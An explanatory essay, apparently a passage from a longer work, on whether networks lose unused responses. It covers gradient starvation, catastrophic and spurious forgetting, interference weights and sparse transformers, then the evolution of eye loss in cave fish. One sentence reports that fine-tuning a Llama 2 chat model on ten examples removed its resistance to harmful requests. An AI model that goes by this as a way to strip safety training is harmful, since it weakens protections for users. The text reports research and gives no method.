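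Most layers have separate weights for reading and writing. The cross-talk from an input then adds an average squared error of

$$s^2\,(v\cdot w)^2,$$

where $s^2$ is the input's variance, $w$ holds the weights that read it, and $v$ holds the weights from the hidden units to the disturbed output. This is the same penalty that the task loss puts on any irrelevant input, so competition adds no separate force. It falls with the input's frequency and disappears when the input is silent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that expected interference depends on how often the interfering inputs are on as well as on how much their directions overlap.

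A silent input with large starting weights occupies part of the hidden layer, according to the formula for $D_i$. But it doesn't reduce the room for the useful inputs, which can use the same directions because the silent input is never on at the same time as any of them.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows that the pressure from rare inputs can be very weak. It trained toy models with 20 inputs and 20 hidden dimensions, so every input could have had its own direction. When inputs were off 95% of the time, about 8% of them still shared directions. When they were off 99% of the time, about 82% did. This happened because the models had not trained long enough for gradient descent to separate inputs that were on so rarely.

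Whether a model with limited capacity keeps its rare inputs can depend on weight decay. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained a similar toy model on 1,000 inputs of very different frequencies, with between 10 and 100 hidden dimensions. With strong decay, the model kept roughly as many inputs as it had dimensions, mostly the most frequent ones. With negative decay, which pushes each input's weights towards a length of 1, it kept nearly all the inputs.

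Competition can still change the response to a silent input indirectly, by changing how the hidden units it feeds affect the output. Suppose the input feeds a unit with a weight of 0.7, and the unit's outgoing weight is 1. If training adapts the unit to another input and moves its outgoing weight to −2, the silent input's weight stays at 0.7. Switching that input on would then change the output by −1.4 instead of 0.7, twice the size and in the opposite direction.

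Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, trained a small network on a series of artificial tasks, each with its own set of properties. The network had too few hidden dimensions for all the properties, so some had to share directions. The properties that faded fastest had weak representations that overlapped heavily with others. Strong representations faded less, even when they overlapped heavily. Training also replayed some old examples, so the old properties still appeared occasionally, and the results may understate how much a response can change when its input disappears altogether.

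### Redundant inputs compete for the error

Redundant inputs compete to reduce the same error, rather than for shared capacity. Once the model predicts the target well from one of them, little error remains. Gradient descent changes weights only in response to error, so the weights on the other inputs then change little.

Take two identical inputs with a variance of 1, and a target of twice their common value. The slope is the same for both weights:

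$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = w_1 + w_2 - 2.$$

Each step therefore changes both weights by the same amount. If they start at 0 and 0.7, they end at 0.65 and 1.35. Without weight decay to even them out, the difference of 0.7 never changes. Neither input pushes the other out, although the network needs only one of them. If one later fails and reads zero, the network loses that input's share of the answer.

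An input that is already in use is even harder to displace. Suppose the network has learned the task from the second input alone, with a weight of 2, and then receives the first input as well. If the new weight starts at 0, there is no error, so neither weight changes. If it starts at 0.3, the output is slightly too large, and the new weight settles at 0.15 and the old one at 1.85.

A better copy can displace an established input, however. Suppose the second input is the first plus random noise with a variance of 0.1. The loss is then

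$$L = \tfrac12(w_1+w_2-2)^2 + \tfrac12(0.1)\,w_2^2.$$

The task loss has its minimum at $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 0$, so gradient descent removes the noisy copy. With a learning rate of 0.01, the noisy copy's weight eventually halves about every 1,400 steps. The copy is removed because its noise is irrelevant variation, which the task loss penalises. Exact copies and copies that have gone silent have no such noise.

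In classifiers, an input that the network learns quickly can stop it from learning others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*, for the case where frequent inputs slow the learning of rarer ones. Under the logistic loss, the size of an example's gradient is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{z}},$$

where $z$ is the output in favour of the correct class. This factor is 0.5 when the network has no opinion and 0.0067 when $z$ is 5. An example that the network already classifies confidently has almost no further effect on its weights.

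Suppose one input always equals the correct label, $+1$ or $-1$, and a second input equals the label on one example in 100 and is zero on the rest. Both weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.1. After 1,500 full-batch steps, the first weight is about 5 and the second about 0.05. Without the first input, the second weight would have reached about 0.63. The first input slows the growth of the second weight, but gradient descent still increases that weight, so if it were already large, it would stay large.

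In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) trained a ReLU network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When the horizontal position alone was enough to separate the classes, even by a small margin, the network ignored the vertical position. Longer training, weight decay and Adam did not change this. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could no longer separate the classes, the network used both positions. They also prove that strengthening one feature can reduce the network's final response to another. The proof assumes a linearised network and a penalty on squared weights, so it doesn't describe plain gradient descent exactly.

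One test of the effect used images of coloured digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label on 80% or 90% of the training images but on only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, which limited what the network could learn from shape. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images, compared with 73.0% for one trained on grey images. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which keeps confident examples from losing their gradients, raised accuracy to 68.4%.

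The network with the penalty learned shape but kept using colour. On blank images with only the misleading colours, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network. This supports the view that competition for error can stop a network from learning to use an input without removing one it already uses. However, the network may also have kept colour because it was a better guide than shape during training.

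### Leftover connections in a small language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, measured how much of a trained language model is unnecessary. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, they trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The model carries information as a list of 256 numbers, far too few to give every token its own direction.

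They then calculated *virtual weights*, each of which is the total direct effect of one part of the model on another. For example, the input table has a row $e$ of 256 numbers for the token "IN", and the output side has a row $u$ of 256 numbers for "utions". The virtual weight between the two tokens is

$$u\cdot e = u_1e_1 + u_2e_2 + \dots + u_{256}e_{256},$$

which is how much "IN" directly raises the model's score for "utions" as the next token. Training never adjusts a virtual weight on its own. It can only change the rows, and each row takes part in thousands of other virtual weights.

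Turner and colleagues expanded the whole model in this way, including its attention. They replaced its middle layer with a more readable approximation and kept track of the small error this caused. The result had about 331 million virtual weights. They scored each by its *effectiveness*, meaning how much removing it would change the model's predictions, averaged over 537 million tokens of training text. They then removed the least effective ones and measured the loss on new text:

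| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

The full model's loss was 3.38 nats. An increase of 0.01 nats means the model typically gives the correct next token about 1% less probability. Most of the connections therefore contribute very little, but they are still there.

The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. Other paths through the model usually outweigh it, so its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the strongest weights from "IN". Turner and colleagues attribute such weights to interference. They say the two rows are useful elsewhere, and fitting so many connections into 256 dimensions creates this one as a side effect. Here, limited capacity created an unneeded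 connection rather than removing one.

"IN" occurs in the training text and its row receives gradients, so it is not a silent input. Only its combination with "utions" is missing from the text. The gradient pushes against the connection, because giving "utions" any probability after "IN" slightly raises the loss. But the increase is tiny, and lowering the virtual weight means changing rows that serve other purposes. More training might have lowered the weight further, as the loss was still falling when training stopped.

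The model was trained with Adam and no weight decay, so the result doesn't show how many leftovers would survive decay. The procedure also differed slightly from plain gradient descent because it used mini-batches and rescaled the weights to a fixed norm. The rescaling can keep an unneeded row from shrinking away. The 70% figure doesn't mean that the model could lose 70% of its real weights, because removing a virtual weight doesn't correspond to removing any particular real one. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly the number of real weights in the model, its predictions became much worse.

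### Forcing most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made weights compete explicitly for a limited number of nonzero entries. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every AdamW step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They tightened the limit gradually over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in 1,000.

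To see how much of a model each skill needed, the researchers removed as many parts as they could for each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the matching mark, while keeping the loss on that task low. The remaining circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary dense models with a similar training loss. The circuit for quotation marks needed only 9 connections. Ordinary training had evidently spread these skills over many more connections than they required.

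The designers imposed this sparsity explicitly by limiting the number of nonzero weights. At a given model size, a stricter limit made predictions worse. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability. They trained the sparse models with a weight decay of 0.1, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of decay from that of the limit.

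This procedure would probably set a silent input's weights to zero. Weight decay shrinks them while useful weights grow, so they soon fall below the cut-off. Gao and colleagues keep calculating gradients for weights they have set to zero, so useful ones can return. A silent input's weights have no gradient, so they would stay at exactly zero. Weight decay alone would shrink them but never make them exactly zero.

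## Can learning other things destroy the response to an unused input?

Interference is the remaining candidate in step 2 of the argument against removal. Learning other things can change the outgoing weights of the hidden units that a silent input feeds, and so change the response to that input.

### A frozen weight with a changing effect

Suppose a network has two inputs, A and B, and one hidden unit:

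$$\hat y = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_A x_A + w_B x_B).$$

Earlier training has left the network with $w_A = 1$, $w_B = 2$ and $v = 1$, so A alone gives an output of 1 and B alone gives 2. From now on, $x_A$ is 0 and $x_B$ is 1 on every example, and the network has to learn a new target for B. The loss is half the squared error.

If the new target is −2, the output is too high by 4. The slope is $4 \times 2 = 8$ for $v$, $4 \times 1 = 4$ for $w_B$ and zero for $w_A$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step takes $v$ to 0.92 and $w_B$ to 1.96. As in the two-weight chain, small steps keep $w_B^2 - v^2$ almost constant, in this case close to 3, so training ends at about $v = -1$ and $w_B = 2$. The weight $w_A$ is still exactly 1, but A alone now gives an output of about −1.

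Other targets for B have other effects on A:

| New target for B | Final $v$ | Final $w_B$ | Output for A alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.66 | 2.40 | 1.66 |
| 2 (no change) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 |
| −2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

Training can therefore strengthen, cancel or reverse the response to A without changing A's own weight. Unlike weight decay, it does not consistently push the response towards zero. The response ends at zero only if the new task requires $v = 0$, and a later task could bring it back.

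An undirected change can still ruin a skill, much as random mutations can ruin a gene that natural selection no longer preserves. If a network picks the one right answer out of a hundred, any change to its scores that makes it pick another answer makes it wrong.

The damage also depends on the starting weights. Suppose $v$ starts at 2 and $w_B$ at 1, and the new target for B is again −2. Then $w_B$ reaches zero first, when $v$ has fallen only to 1.73. The unit stops responding to B and receives no more gradient, so it fails to learn the new target, but the response to A keeps 87% of its original size.

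The response to an input is safest if it depends on hidden units that no other input activates. If a unit is active only when A is on, training without A changes neither its incoming nor its outgoing weights, so the response to A can survive that training. Limited capacity makes this separation harder because more inputs have to share units.

For a network with many hidden units, the change in the response to A after one step on a new example is

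$$-\eta\,e\sum_j h_j^{\text{new}}\,h_j^{A},$$

where $e$ is the error on the new example, and $h_j^{\text{new}}$ and $h_j^{A}$ are the outputs of unit $j$ for the new example and for A alone. The sum measures how much the two patterns of hidden activity overlap. In the first step above it is $2 \times 1$, which gives a change of $-0.01 \times 4 \times 2 = -0.08$. The formula is exact here because A is silent, so its incoming weights don't change. In a deeper network, changes in the later layers matter too.

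### Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers call a sudden, severe loss of this kind *catastrophic forgetting* or catastrophic interference. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it with a network that learned simple sums. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the experiment. The network first learned the 17 sums of single digits that include a 1, and then trained only on sums that include a 2. Its accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five passes through the new ones, to 1% after ten passes, and to zero after 15.

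Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, repeated the experiment with two sets of 16 sums that had none in common. The network had 28 inputs, 50 hidden units and 24 outputs. The average number of correct answers on the old sums fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the new ones and to 2.8 after five.

Their network happened to have an input that was off throughout the second stage. The network represented each digit by switching on three neighbouring inputs out of twelve, so 1 and 2 shared two inputs. None of the new sums began with a 1, so the input that distinguishes a leading 1 from a leading 2 stayed off. The weights on that input had no gradient, but the network still lost the old sums. Both sets of sums used the other inputs and all the hidden units, so training on the new sums could change the rest of the network.

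French attributes catastrophic forgetting largely to overlap between the patterns of hidden activity for old and new material. He reduced it by training networks so that only a few hidden units were strongly active for each example. Networks with such sparse activity have more trouble telling similar examples apart. They also generalise less well, because the overlap that causes forgetting also helps a network apply what it has learned to new examples.

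Modern language models often lose much less than the addition network did. The 2025 paper *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* lists earlier fine-tuning studies in which scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about 2% in one case and about 10% in another. These scores are averages over many subjects, so a small drop can hide the complete loss of a rarely used response.

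### Is the response destroyed or only disconnected?

Relearning speed can help show whether the weights behind a lost response remain. In the example where B's new target is 0, the network no longer responds to A, but $w_A$ is still 1 and only $v$ has to recover. If the network then trains on A alone with a target of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, it takes 15 steps to regain 90% of the response. A network that starts with both weights at 0.1 takes 34 steps.

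But slow relearning is only weak evidence that nothing survived. In the example where training reversed the response, $v$ is −1 and $w_A$ is 1. Retraining on A shrinks both weights equally until the response gets stuck at zero. A network with more hidden units could usually avoid getting stuck, but it might still relearn slowly.

Hetherington and Seidenberg used relearning to test their addition network. After the stage with the 2s, it got only 12.5% of the old sums right. They then trained it on the old sums mixed with new sums that included a 3. It got 86.3% of the old sums right after three passes and 97.5% after five.

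During those five passes, the network improved at a similar rate on the 3s, which it had never learned, so the rapid recovery isn't by itself strong evidence of surviving memory. The network did clearly better on the old sums only over the first 25 passes. In a control, a new network learned the two sets equally well, so the old sums weren't easier. Something specific to them had survived, but general practice at addition probably explains much of the rapid recovery. A fair test needs to compare relearning with how fast the same network learns new material of equal difficulty.

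However, French reports that later studies found networks without such quick recovery, and describes an experiment on rats with a similar result. The rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then 8, then 40 again. They adapted to the final change no faster than to the one before it. Rats that had first learned both delays together could later switch between them quickly.

In a stricter test, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, 2025) trained a language model on facts about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers, and then taught it to answer questions about them. Next, they trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

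To see whether the model still had the original facts, they took copies of it during the second stage, trained each for one pass on half the original questions, and tested it on the other half. This retraining could remind the model how to answer such questions, but couldn't supply the answers in the test. Accuracy on the test half was nearly 100% for the copy taken after 150 steps, and 96% for the copy taken at the end of the stage. The model had kept nearly all the facts but lost the ability to give them as answers, which the paper calls *spurious forgetting*.

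The same paper reports a similar result for safety training. It scored a Llama 2 chat model's safety based on how often the model resisted harmful requests. Fine-tuning on ten examples reduced the score from 100% to 0%, and fine-tuning on ten refusals then raised it to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the original training survived, because ten refusals might also teach a model without safety training to refuse.

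### Old facts can return without retraining

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that old facts can come back while a model trains only on new ones. They first taught a small transformer facts about two groups of 2,000 invented people. For each kind of fact, such as a person's employer, the two groups' answers came from different halves of the possible answers. They then trained the model on 500 new people.

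When the new answers came from both halves, accuracy on the old facts declined slowly. When they all came from one half, accuracy on old facts with answers from that half changed little at first, but accuracy on old facts with answers from the other half collapsed. Accuracy on those facts then partly recovered while the model was still training only on the new people, and later declined again.

They explain the collapse with an equation similar to the one above. The questions are all worded similarly, so their internal representations overlap. If the errors on the new facts all push towards the same half of the answers, the old representations shift that way together. The representations still differ from each other, but the shift affects the model's answer more than those differences do.

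The recovery depends on *normalisation*, a step that rescales a network's activity to a standard size. Because the total size is fixed, a large shift shared by all the facts shrinks the differences between them. This does little harm while the model is getting the new facts wrong. Once it has learned them individually, the shift starts to obscure them too, so training reverses it, and the model can recall many of the old facts again. Meanwhile, smaller changes that differ from fact to fact keep accumulating and cause the later decline.

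Palit and colleagues tested the explanation by subtracting the average change in the answer scores from the scores of each old fact. The collapse disappeared, and only the slow decline remained. Weight decay can't explain either effect, because it would have shrunk an unused weight by less than 0.5% over the 1,200 steps.

They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, without weight decay, and tracked 422 facts it already knew. When they trained it on invented people whose names gave no clue to the answers, the old facts disappeared, returned and then slowly declined. When they trained it on real products and their manufacturers, the old facts didn't return.

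The team then removed the strongest component of the total change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost facts in both cases, whereas removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The edit used no examples of the old facts, so it couldn't have taught them again. The facts that never returned on their own were therefore mostly hidden as well.

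None of these language-model experiments strictly isolates a silent input. Later training leaves out the old people and facts but still includes many of the words in the questions, so the weights on those words can change. The results therefore show what happens to unused knowledge rather than to a single frozen weight.

### What determines the damage?

The formula for a single step contains the learning rate, the error and the overlap, and the error depends partly on which correct answer the model has to learn. Suppose both 2.5 and −2 would be acceptable answers for B in the example with one hidden unit. Training towards 2.5 changes the response to A from 1 to 1.19, while training towards −2 reverses the response to A.

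*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports a similar difference between two ways of training language models. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers that someone else supplies. In *on-policy reinforcement learning* (RL), it produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a model with about three billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They tried many settings of each method and measured forgetting on six unrelated tests.

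At the same performance on the new task, RL hardly changed the models' scores on the unrelated tests, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially. RL kept this advantage even when the models learned only from their own correct answers, so the advantage doesn't come from penalising wrong answers.

The best predictor of forgetting was how much the model's answers to the new task had changed. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this by *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. In the language models, a curve based on this measure accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small network that had learned to recognise digits and clothing and was then trained only to tell even digits from odd ones, it accounted for 96%. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%.

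Shenfeld and colleagues also used the small network to test this more directly. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even digit, so they could choose the correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL, which is good evidence that RL reduces forgetting by keeping outputs close to the original model's. They say they don't yet know why a larger change on the new task does more damage to old ones. Based on the single-step formula, part of the reason may be that targets close to the current outputs produce smaller errors.

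How far the weights move is a poor predictor of damage to an old response, because the direction matters too. A small change to a shared outgoing weight may reverse the response, even though large changes to weights it doesn't use have no effect on it. The size of a change relative to the original weight may still be useful. Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, use this ratio to help decide which fine-tuning changes to discard. They report that their method limits forgetting to 0.25% and keeps 99.67% of the accuracy on the new task.

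The learning rate can affect the result of training as well as its speed. In the example with a target of −2 for B, small steps leave the response to A at about −1, but a learning rate of 0.2 leaves it at −1.25. Once the steps are small, lowering the rate further changes little except the number of steps.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models with 6 million weights trained on English and then Spanish. They stopped each run at the same loss on Spanish text. Lower learning rates during Spanish training caused less forgetting of English, but with diminishing returns. Eventually, halving the rate only doubled the number of steps. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, higher rates also deepened the temporary collapse, so part of the extra forgetting was reversible.

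The effect of longer training varies. In the example, damage stops once the network has learned the new target, even if training continues. The small transformer lost the old facts early, partly recovered them and then got worse at them again, so a test at one moment could mislead. The timing depended more on how well the model had learned the new facts than on the number of steps. Changing the learning rate and batch size changed the number of steps before recall of the old facts reached its lowest point by a factor of three, but accuracy on the new facts was always nearly the same at that point.

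*Replay* mixes old examples into the new training, so that losing the old responses raises the loss. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 2 million weights on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding with only the last three digits kept. Training on each new task made the model forget the earlier ones. When the model also trained on examples of earlier tasks that it had generated itself, it forgot none of them. But replay can directly protect only the responses that its examples use. If the silent input is off in those examples too, losing the response to it still doesn't raise the loss.

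## Why do animals lose organs they no longer use?

Step 3 of the argument against removal is the claim that animals lose an organ because of the energy it uses. Darwin disagreed. He thought useless eyes could hardly harm an animal living in the dark, and he attributed their loss "wholly to disuse" (quoted in Protas, Conrad and colleagues, 2007, *Regressive Evolution in the Mexican Cave Tetra, Astyanax mexicanus*). Biologists still disagree about why such organs are lost, and they consider three causes.

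Natural selection favours a smaller organ when the organ uses energy without helping the animal. Individuals with a smaller version have more energy for growth and reproduction, so they leave more offspring.

Animals can lose a useless organ through *mutation accumulation* even if keeping it has no disadvantage. Random mutations damage genes in every generation. While an organ is useful, animals with damaged copies of its genes leave fewer offspring, which keeps those copies rare. Once the organ is useless, a damaged copy does no harm, so it spreads or disappears by chance (genetic drift).

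We can work out how fast this happens. Suppose a population has $N$ animals with two copies of a gene each, and mutation damages each copy with probability $u$ per generation. That gives $2Nu$ newly damaged copies per generation. A harmless new copy has a chance of $1/(2N)$ of eventually replacing all the others, so damaged versions take over at a rate of

$$2Nu\times\frac{1}{2N} = u$$

per generation, whatever the size of the population. If $u$ is one in a million, the average wait for a particular gene is about a million generations. An organ that depends on many genes will start to deteriorate sooner.

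*Pleiotropy* means that one gene affects several traits. A mutation might improve a fish's sense of taste and also stunt its eyes. In a river, selection would probably remove the mutation. In a dark cave, it could spread because of the better sense of taste, and the eyes would shrink as a side effect, even if keeping them did the fish no harm.

Each cause leads to different expectations:

| Cause | What we should find |
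| --- | --- |
| Selection against the cost | The organ uses a lot of energy, and animals without it do better where it is useless |
| Mutation accumulation | Loss is slow, affects cheap organs too, and is faster where the mutation rate is higher |
| Pleiotropy | The gene changes that damage the organ also improve something else |

### What an eye costs

Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015) calculated in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* that vision takes up 15% of resting metabolism in a Mexican tetra that weighs 1 gram and 5% in one that weighs 8.5 grams. These figures include the eyes and the optic tectum, a part of the brain that processes what the eyes detect. According to Gizmodo, the team removed brains and eyes from fish with and without working vision, kept the organs alive in artificial cerebrospinal fluid and measured their oxygen use.

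Vision takes a smaller share of a fish's energy as the fish grows, because the eyes and brain grow more slowly than the rest of the body. Young fish would therefore save the largest share by losing their eyes. An active fish uses more energy than a resting one, which would make vision a smaller share of its total energy use.

An eye needs at least as much energy in the dark as in the light. Protas and colleagues report that the vertebrate retina uses about 50% more oxygen in the dark. Its light-sensitive cells also replace about a tenth of their outer discs every day.

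Losing an eye probably saves the energy needed to maintain it, rather than the energy needed to build it. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023) explain in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* that a cave fish embryo still starts to build an eye. The cells of its retina keep dividing, but many of them then die and the eye degenerates. Eyes may take little energy to build, as an older objection to selection held, but that objection doesn't address the energy needed to maintain them in an adult.

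Cave fish save energy in other ways too. In *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism* (2014), Moran and colleagues compared surface and cave fish swimming at the same speed, each in its natural cycle of light or darkness. The cave fish used 27% less energy because their metabolism didn't rise during the day. This result makes it more plausible that caves favour fish that use less energy.

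It is less certain whether the fish are short of food. Culver and colleagues report that Charles Breder, who observed the fish in their caves for years, doubted it. They reply that food may have been scarcer when the fish first colonised the caves, and that darkness makes any food harder to find.

*Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* raises a similar doubt about a different cave fish, *Eigenmannia*, which senses its surroundings with an electric field. Producing such a field can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy, and the cave fish produce stronger fields on average than their surface relatives. The paper infers that the cave fish have enough food and that their eyes probably disappeared without strong selection to save energy. That inference is weak, because a fish can benefit from using a lot of energy on a sense that finds food and still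 benefit from losing eyes that don't help it do so.

### What crosses between cave and surface fish reveal

Eyes use a lot of energy, which makes selection against them plausible but doesn't show that it happened. Protas and colleagues looked for evidence in the fish's genes. Cave and surface tetras can still interbreed, so the team crossed surface fish with fish from the Pachón cave and bred the offspring with each other. The 539 grandchildren inherited different mixtures of cave and surface DNA. If fish with the cave version of a stretch of DNA tended to have smaller eyes, that stretch probably contained a gene that affects eye size.

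The team found 12 such regions for the size of the eye or its lens, and the cave version reduced the size in all of them. They found 13 regions for the number of dark pigment cells. The cave version reduced the number of cells in eight of these and increased it in five, even though cave fish are paler overall. If the cave versions had the same underlying tendency to reduce both traits, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

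Protas and colleagues concluded that selection shrank the eyes, while drift or pleiotropy reduced the pigment. They argued that strong selection against pigment would probably not have left five variants that increase it.

However, mutation accumulation could also explain why all the eye variants make eyes smaller. Random damage to the genes for a complex organ is more likely to shrink it than to enlarge it. Culver and colleagues describe the modern version of Darwin's view as a build-up of harmless mutations that reduce structures. The comparison with pigment is evidence against this explanation only if random damage is about as likely to reduce pigment as to reduce eyes.

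Eye loss may also have affected the pigment results. Many fish use their eyes to match their colour to the background. *A pleiotropic interaction between vision loss and hypermelanism* argues that losing their sight made early cave fish produce more dark pigment. In the crosses by Protas and colleagues, fish with smaller eyes tended to have slightly more pigment cells at three of the four places the team examined. Some of the variants that increased pigment may therefore have done so by impairing vision, in which case they aren't evidence of how selection acted on pigment itself.

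Another blind cave fish, *Triplophysa rosa*, provides more direct evidence that pigment genes can decay once they are less important. *A Splicing Mutation in mitfa is Involved in the Depigmentation of Cavefish* found two damaged pigment genes in this species. The fish's pigment genes also showed signs of relaxed selection, meaning that natural selection had been less likely to remove harmful mutations from them.

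### Did better feeding cost the fish their eyes?

The developmental evidence for pleiotropy comes from *hedgehog* genes, which help direct the growth of jaws, teeth and taste buds. Protas and colleagues report that when Yamamoto and others increased the activity of two of these genes on one side of surface-fish embryos, the eye on that side failed to develop normally. Cave fish might therefore have lost their eyes because they evolved better mouths for finding food in the dark.

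The experiment is good evidence that more hedgehog activity can shrink an eye. The other half of the explanation, that selection for better feeding raised this activity in caves, is harder to establish. If such selection were the main cause of eye loss, the regions of DNA that shrink the eyes should also affect feeding. In the Pachón crosses, six of the 12 eye and lens regions overlapped with regions for jaws, teeth or taste buds. But the regions that didn't overlap accounted for 23% of the variation in eye size, compared with 9% for those that did. Fish with smaller eyes also didn't reliably have longer jaws or more taste buds. Protas and colleagues concluded that hedgehog activity couldn't be the only explanation.

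A later version of the argument involves behaviour. Cave fish swim towards vibrations in the water, which probably helps them find food. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* linked this behaviour to eye loss because two regions of DNA affected both. Borowsky (2013), in *Eye regression in blind Astyanax cavefish may facilitate the evolution of an adaptive behavior*, replied that this does not establish pleiotropy, because a region can contain many genes, so one gene may affect the eye and a neighbour the behaviour. He thought all three causes had probably played a part.

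Feeding tests also count against a close link between eye loss and skill at catching prey. In *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae are independent from eye loss*, Espinasa, Bibliowicz and colleagues (2014) found that young cave fish catch prey in the dark better than surface fish do, but that hybrids with smaller eyes had no advantage over other hybrids.

Recent work is still divided. In the preprint *Cave evolution on repeat*, Richards, Moran and colleagues (2026) crossed a surface fish with fish from three caves, which represent at least two separate origins of cave fish, and analysed about 1,300 of the grandchildren. Of the 15 regions of the genome that affected eye size, one also affected sleep, and none overlapped with regions that affected how much the fish ate or their early body fat. This is evidence against widespread pleiotropy among those traits, but the team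 did not measure jaws or taste buds, which are central to the hedgehog explanation.

By contrast, *Analysis of multi-trait evolution across independently evolved cavefish populations* found that several cave traits vary together in hybrids, often in the same pairs across different caves. The paper describes this as consistent with a large role for pleiotropy or for neighbouring genes that fish inherit together. Both results can be right, because traits may vary together through many genes whose individual effects are too small to detect, or because one trait influences another during a fish's life. Richards and colleagues also found weak correlations between eye size and sleep in two of their three crosses.

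### How strong would selection have to be?

Sighted fish from the surface sometimes enter the caves and breed there, bringing undamaged eye genes. *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish* (Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) models how strong selection would have to be for blindness to evolve anyway.

Suppose $k$ genes contribute equally to blindness, and the blindness variant of each has frequency $q$ in the cave. Let $s$ be the advantage of a fish that has only blindness variants over one that has none. In each generation, selection raises $q$ by about

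$$\frac{s}{2k}\,q(1-q).$$

If a fraction $m$ of the adults come from the surface, where blindness variants are rare, immigration lowers $q$ by about $mq$. The two balance when

$$s = \frac{2km}{1-q}.$$

With the 12 regions that Protas and colleagues found, blindness variants reach a frequency of one half only if $s$ is about 48 times $m$, and 90% only if $s$ is about 240 times $m$. If a single gene with a large effect caused blindness, its variant would reach one half with $s$ only about four times $m$, unless it affected only fish with two copies.

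Cartwright and colleagues use estimates that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 of the adults in a cave are immigrants in each generation. At those rates, blind fish would have needed an advantage of at least 0.5%, and perhaps as much as 50%. Genes with advantages of 2% to 70% have spread rapidly in other wild populations, so even the upper estimate is possible.

Without any selection for blindness, the balance between mutation and immigration keeps the blindness variants at a frequency of

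$$q = \frac{mQ+u}{m+u},$$

approximately, where $Q$ is their frequency on the surface. The paper's values are $Q = 0.01$ and $u = 10^{-6}$. Even at the lowest estimate of immigration, $q$ would be only about 2%. For mutation alone to make the blindness variants more common than the working ones, immigrants would have to make up less than about one in a million of the adults. In a cave with 1,000 fish, that is one immigrant every 1,000 generations.

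Whether mutation alone could explain the loss also depends on how long the fish have lived in the caves. Cartwright and colleagues assume two to three million years, or about five million generations, which would give mutations enough time if the caves were isolated. *Expression of extraocular opsin genes and light-dependent basal activity of blind cavefish* gives a minimum of only 20,000 years. At two or three generations a year, mutation at the same rate would damage 4% to 6% of the copies of any one gene in that time. Culver and colleagues note that some models with many genes allow enough time for neutral loss, so age alone can't show whether the loss was neutral.

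The model is good evidence that mutation accumulation alone didn't cause blindness in cave populations that kept receiving migrants, but it doesn't show why selection favoured blindness. Cartwright and colleagues point out that laboratory experiments found no difference in survival between blind and sighted fish, in darkness or in light, although an advantage as large as the one they calculate should have been detectable.

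In the 1920s, the zoologist Ray Lankester proposed that cave fish may evolve blindness because fish that can see swim towards the light and leave the cave. More of the fish left to breed would then be blind, just as if sighted fish had died. If 2% more sighted than blind fish left in each generation, blindness would evolve considerably more easily, even if eyes used no energy.

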